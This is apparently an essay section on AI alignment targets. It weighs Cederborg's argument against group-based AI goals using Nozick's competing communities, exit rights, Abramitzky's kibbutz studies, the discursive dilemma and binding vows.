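Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* offers one argument for the claim. Cederborg used the cruel majority of 51% to criticise particular voting rules, but went on to argue that the problem lies with any AI that does what a group wants. A very capable AI would get around most restrictions, so a person's safety depends on the AI's preferences about her, and she needs meaningful influence over which ones it adopts. Cederborg argues that no AI can give everyone this influence and still do what a group wants. If a right to leave amounts to such influence, an AI that honours it no longer has a group base.

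The proof uses a single case. An AI takes its goal from billions of people, including Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, and the AI can change him without side effects. The AI must either leave Dave alone, which is not what the group wants, or change him, which means adopting a preference about him that he had no control over.

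Cederborg also stipulates that nobody in the group cares about personal autonomy or would see the change as a violation of Dave's rights. Real people do care about such things, and if enough of them thought Dave should decide what to do with his own knuckles, an AI that served them would leave him alone. But Dave would then be safe only because other people happened to be tolerant. Cederborg compares this to a world where everyone cares only about cheesecake. An AI that did what people wanted and an AI built to maximise cheesecake would behave alike there, despite being different designs.

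The example also assumes that everyone feels equally strongly. If the AI weighed strength of feeling, Dave could win if he cared enough. But in a group of four thousand, he would have to care more than 3,999 times as much as each of the others, and even then he would not control the result.

A more important condition is that everyone agrees the group's will is to stop the knuckle-cracking. Many real groups have rules about what counts as their will. If, under its constitution, a club takes no position on members' private habits, an AI could do what the club wants and leave Dave alone, even if every other member hated the noise. Cederborg could reply that the constitution expresses a preference for autonomy, which the example excludes. That reply is consistent, but it limits the conclusion to groups without such rules.

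The argument also depends on what "meaningful influence" means. A defendant who testifies may influence the jury and still lose. If Dave's influence is of this kind, an AI could give him a serious hearing and then change him anyway. The two aims conflict only if influence means something close to a veto, which seems to be what Cederborg intends, at least in this case. With a veto the argument is sound, but it shows little more than that a group cannot always get its way about Dave if he can block its decisions.

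Even then, it does not establish the reduction claim. An AI that gives people a veto over preferences about themselves may not be a pure group AI, but it need not be a collection of individual ones. It could base its plans for the harvest on the whole community's preferences and its plans for Dave's knuckles on Dave's preferences.

Dave also has nowhere to go, because the AI takes its goal from everyone. Suppose he belonged to one community among many. Its AI could do what the group wanted with its members, but Dave could keep his habit by leaving. That would give him some influence, but the AI might still aim to change him after he left. Designers would do better to give it no such aims for former members than to rely on an outside authority to restrain it. The AI might also change him before he left, removing his reason to go. A right to leave is therefore worth little unless the guarantee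 also gives every member a veto on one matter, direct changes to what they want.

### Communities that compete for members

In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave a different argument for something like the reduction claim. He imagined that anyone could create a world and its inhabitants, that the inhabitants could do the same, and that everyone could leave for a world they preferred. He then asked which worlds would last. A world in which one man exploits all the others would not last, because the others would prefer the same world without him. More generally, a world lasts only if no group inside it would do better by leaving together.

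These worlds would compete for members as firms compete for workers. Suppose a village would gain 12 from having a particular baker and offers her 8. Another village that would gain as much can offer 9, a third can offer 10, and so on until she gets nearly all of the 12. Nozick concluded that each person in a lasting world receives what she adds to it. A world could divide its gains by another principle, such as equal shares, only if all its members accepted it, because anyone who disagreed would move to a world whose members agreed with her. On this argument, a group with free exit has very little power over its members, because a rival will offer them whatever the group takes from them.

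Nozick noted that in real life nobody can create the companions she would like, it costs money to find out about other communities and move to them, and some communities keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that a real community may therefore last only because its members find it too expensive to move to one they think is better.

A good guarantee would remove some of these barriers to moving, and AIs might reduce others by making communities easier to compare. But even completely free movement would not always produce Nozick's result.

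### Dividing what a group gains by staying together

An invented example, not taken from Nozick or Cederborg, shows what free exit leaves undecided. Three people can each produce 10 a year living alone. Any two of them together produce 20, but all three together produce 45, which is 15 more than they would produce apart.

Suppose that leaving costs a member 4, so she would end up with 6. The other two can then outvote her, give her 6 and keep 19.5 each. If leaving is free, they have to give her at least 10, and they keep 17.5 each. Free exit makes her better off by 4, but she still gets much less than an equal share of 15.

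| | Least that each member will accept | Left for the group to divide |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving costs 4 | 6 | 27 |
| Leaving is free | 10 | 15 |
| Leaving is free and another group offers 15 | 15 | 0 |

When leaving is free and no other group makes an offer, the right to leave does not determine who gets the surplus of 15. The members could share it equally, give more to whoever has children, or let a majority decide. Each of these is a group rule that gives the group authority over how well its members live, although the group cannot push anyone below 10. Individual bases would not avoid the problem, because three AIs that each served one person would still have to agree on a division before anyone could enjoy the surplus.

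Nozick's formula cannot settle the matter here, because each person adds 25 to what the other two could produce, and giving everyone what she adds would take 75 when the group has only 45. Nozick called his argument intuitive and offered no formal proof. He also noticed a related difficulty, that communities might expand indefinitely if a larger one always produced more per head. But he was right that competition matters. If every member could get 15 in an equally good group, each can insist on 15 where she is, and no surplus remains.

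The right to leave with others can have the same effect. Suppose any two members could produce 30 together instead of 20. Each pair will leave unless it gets at least 30, and the only division that satisfies all three pairs is 15 each. If any pair could produce 32, no division would satisfy them all, and the group would keep breaking up as Anna, Ben and Carla did.

Free exit therefore guarantees each member a minimum, which rival groups and the chance to leave with others can raise. A group base reduces to individual ones in this way only if that minimum rises until nothing is left to divide. That seems unlikely in a close community. Nozick himself observed that a major benefit of living somewhere may be taking part in its ordinary social life, which takes the other members almost no effort to provide. The nineteen-year-old's mother and friends are worth a great deal to her, and no rival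 community can offer them. This gives the elders some power over her even if her right to leave is perfectly guaranteed.

### Leaving altogether or refusing one decision

A group base would also reduce completely to individual bases if members could opt out of each decision separately. A right to leave lets the nineteen-year-old reject the community's rules only all at once, so the elders can keep the rule on schooling, and even add others, as long as she still prefers life there to life elsewhere. If she could veto decisions about herself, she could refuse any one rule and stay. She would then have an individual base for those decisions, and the AI would have to teach her chemistry.

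Nozick thought that a community need not let members stay while opting out of its rules. A kibbutz, an Israeli commune, may refuse to let a member opt out of equal sharing, even if that would be easy to arrange, because the kibbutz would then become a different kind of group. He wrote that a dissenter has "no right that the others cooperate in making his nonconformity feasible". Yet he held that a nation must let its citizens opt out of such arrangements. His reason was that people in a face-to-face community cannot avoid seeing what offends them, whereas people in a nation often can. A small community may also own its land in common, which would entitle it to set the rules there.

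The point about offence would justify too much. Close neighbours cannot avoid hearing knuckles crack, so Dave would have less protection in a village than in a country, although he would need it most in a village. Nozick himself left open how far a village majority could go in banning what it disliked on public streets. His remark about cooperation is more useful. If an AI can teach the nineteen-year-old chemistry without taking anything from anyone, the other members need only leave her alone. A loan from the common fund is different, because they would be paying for it.

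Nozick also considered an option between leaving and a veto. A community may adopt rules that a longtime member dislikes, and telling her to leave is harsher than telling a newcomer not to join. He suggested that people could join under a contract that entitled them to compensation for such changes, which they might spend on moving away. This would help someone who joined as an adult on known terms, but not the nineteen-year-old, who was born under the rule on schooling.

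Vetoes can also prevent something that everyone wants. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen imagined two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the second man enjoy it. The second would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man controls his own reading, the prude doesn't read the book and the second man does, although both would prefer that the prude read it. The example supports Cederborg's conclusion from a weaker assumption, since even an AI that acted for a group only when its members were unanimous could not always leave each of them in charge of his own affairs.

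### What kept the kibbutzim together

The history of the kibbutzim shows how much a group can ask of members who are free to leave. For decades, members pooled everything they earned and received equal shares. Skilled members could usually earn more in a city, which gave them a reason to leave, and their departure could have left little to share. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) investigates why so many stayed.

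Part of the answer is that members who left lost their share of the kibbutz's property. As Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine, "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house". For many years, kibbutzim also discouraged members from studying subjects, such as law, that would have been useful elsewhere.

In Abramitzky's model, people join before they know how much they will be able to earn. Each contributes wealth worth *K*, which stays behind if they leave. Suppose half turn out to earn 14 and half 6. The average is 10, so an equal share is 10 + *K*. A high earner would have 14 outside, so she will stay for an equal share only if *K* is at least 4. If *K* is 5, everyone gets 15 and nobody gains by leaving. If *K* is 2, equal shares would be 12 and the high earners would leave. The most equal arrangement that keeps them gives them 14 and the low earners 10.

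The kibbutz can share equally in this model only because leaving is expensive. If members could take all their wealth with them, a high earner would have 14 + *K* outside, which is always more than the 10 + *K* she has inside. With *K* at 5, she would stay only if she could take no more than 1 with her. So the more a guarantee of exit requires a community to pay people who leave, the less the community can ask of members who would do well elsewhere.

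Events in the 1980s let Abramitzky test the model. Kibbutzim had borrowed heavily, and a 1985 government programme against inflation left many with debts they could not easily repay. How badly a kibbutz suffered depended largely on luck, such as when it had taken out its loans. Kibbutzim had guaranteed one another's debts, but a new regulation ended this, and some became much poorer than others.

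More than 20% of kibbutz members left between 1983 and 1995, when all kibbutzim still shared equally. Having at least a high-school education raised the chance of leaving by 9.8 percentage points. People in highly skilled jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave, and people in low-skilled jobs were over 9 points less likely. After moving to the city, leavers earned more than similar city natives. By contrast, Abramitzky's *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* found that people who joined kibbutzim had earned less beforehand than people who did not join.

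Most kibbutzim later let members keep some of their own earnings. Among the 184 that Abramitzky studied, a one-standard-deviation increase in wealth raised the estimated chance of keeping full equal sharing from about 14% to 26%. Belonging to the more socialist of the two main kibbutz movements raised it from about 14% to 23%. Wealthier kibbutzim also lost fewer members, but ideology had no clear effect on how many left.

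Abramitzky concluded that wealth mattered more than ideology. Wealth alone accounted for 14% of the variation in equality, ideology alone for 6%, and the two together for 17%. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and ideology was measured crudely, by voting and by the movement each kibbutz belonged to. The evidence that wealth mattered is therefore stronger than the evidence that it mattered more than ideology. *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, which discusses Abramitzky's later book, also advises caution in generalising about departures when the data cover only twelve years.

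The results fit the example of the three people. Kibbutzim that could offer members more than they would have elsewhere kept more control over what members earned, and poorer ones gave up more of it. According to Abramitzky, the most thorough reforms essentially turned kibbutzim into capitalist neighbourhoods, which is close to what the reduction claim predicts. But even extensively reformed kibbutzim kept a "safety net". Free exit greatly reduced the group's authority over income in some places but did not remove it everywhere.

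### Judgements that belong to a group

Not everything a group has can be divided among its members as money can. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that a group can hold a judgement that most of its members reject, and can have good reason to do so. Suppose three members of the farming community must decide whether the common fund should lend the nineteen-year-old money for college. They agree to lend it if the fund can afford the loan and her training would benefit the community, and otherwise to refuse.

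| | Can the fund afford it? | Would her training benefit the community? | Should the fund lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. By majority vote, both conditions for the loan are met, yet the fund should refuse it. To act consistently, the AI must overrule the majority on at least one question. It could accept the majority's answers on the two conditions and lend the money, although two of the three members oppose the loan. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always give a group a complete and consistent set of judgements if it counts members equally and settles every question by the same rule, using only their answers to that question.

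This counts against the reduction claim if the claim is about how the AI decides. Three individual bases would contain three opinions about the loan, two of them against it, and only a group rule could turn those opinions into a decision to lend. Giving everyone a right to leave does not change that. The objection is weaker if the claim is about authority, because a member who dislikes the decision can still leave.

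Cederborg would draw a different lesson, holding that a group has no will for an AI to discover until somebody chooses a rule for combining its members' wishes, and that different rules produce different wills. The loan example supports this, since the AI lends under one reasonable rule and refuses under another. Cederborg also warns against assuming that what a group wants will be good for its members. If a man called Gregg wanted to upload his mind to a computer and leave none of his cells alive, nobody would say that an AI had misunderstood him because his plan was bad for his cells.

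The warning is sound, but a group's judgements can still be real. A parliament has no view on a bill until it has a voting procedure, yet the laws it then passes are real. The warning also implies that some of a group's authority belongs to whoever chose the rule. If the elders decided that the AI should follow majority decisions on loans and ignore the reasons behind them, they settled the nineteen-year-old's case before anyone discussed it, although she, unlike Gregg's cells, can leave.

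### Goods that people can have only together

Some of the goods in the community exist only because people share them. In "Irreducibly Social Goods", the philosopher Charles Taylor contrasted these with ordinary public goods. A dam protects everyone in a valley from floods, but each person could value that protection even if she lived there alone. A common culture is different because what people say and do in it has meaning only against a background they share. The legal philosopher Denise Réaume wrote about a related kind of good, "participatory goods", which people can produce and enjoy only by taking part in them with others. She argued that no individual can have a right to such a good for herself alone, since she could not enjoy it alone.

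An AI that served only the nineteen-year-old could teach her to sing, but she would still need other people to form a choir. Defenders of the reduction claim can answer that a choir needs no authority over its singers. Forty people, each with an individual AI, could agree on a time and a piece of music, and anyone who lost interest could stop coming. People need one another for shared goods of this kind, but that is not enough to show that they need a group base.

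Other shared goods require everyone in the community to take part. Suppose that nobody in the valley works or runs a machine on Sundays, and the members value the quiet. If one farmer may opt out and drive his tractor past the church, everyone loses the quiet. If he may only leave, he can farm on Sundays somewhere else and the others keep it. The group can therefore respect his right to leave, but it cannot let each member decide whether to work on Sundays while living in the valley. Too many departures could still end the custom, because a quiet Sunday means little when few people remain to share it.

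### People who want the group to bind them

Some people do not want to be free to leave. A novice in a convent may want her vows to bind her in thirty years, when she may feel differently, because she wants to make a promise that she cannot drop at any moment. If her wish survives reflection, an AI that served her extrapolated volition would have a reason to hold her to her vows.

Individual bases could therefore turn back into something like a group base. Suppose each of the four thousand farmers had an individual base, and 3,900 of them wanted, on reflection, to live under the community's decisions. Their AIs would apply those decisions to them, and daily life in the valley might look much as it did before. But the nineteen-year-old's AI would teach her chemistry, because the community would now have authority only over people who wanted to be under it.

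Guaranteed exit would prevent the novice from taking a vow she could not break, because her request to leave would always be accepted. Abramitzky's model shows that people with no interest in convents may also lose something. When *K* was 2, high earners received 14 and low earners 10. If everyone could have promised at the start to stay whatever happened, each would have received 12. A cautious person who does not yet know what she will earn would prefer a certain 12 to an even chance of 14 or 10, so she has a reason to want the group to bind everyone, including her.

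A group that could enforce such promises would have an authority that no group with guaranteed exit can have. In this respect the guarantee brings a group base closer to individual ones, however large the surplus. Designers could allow weaker commitments, such as a deposit that members lose if they leave. Members who left a kibbutz lost their share of its property, which worked in much the same way. But a promise gives a group reason to hold only the person who made it. People born on a kibbutz had not agreed to their parents' bargain, and the nineteen-year-old never promised to stop learning at fourteen.
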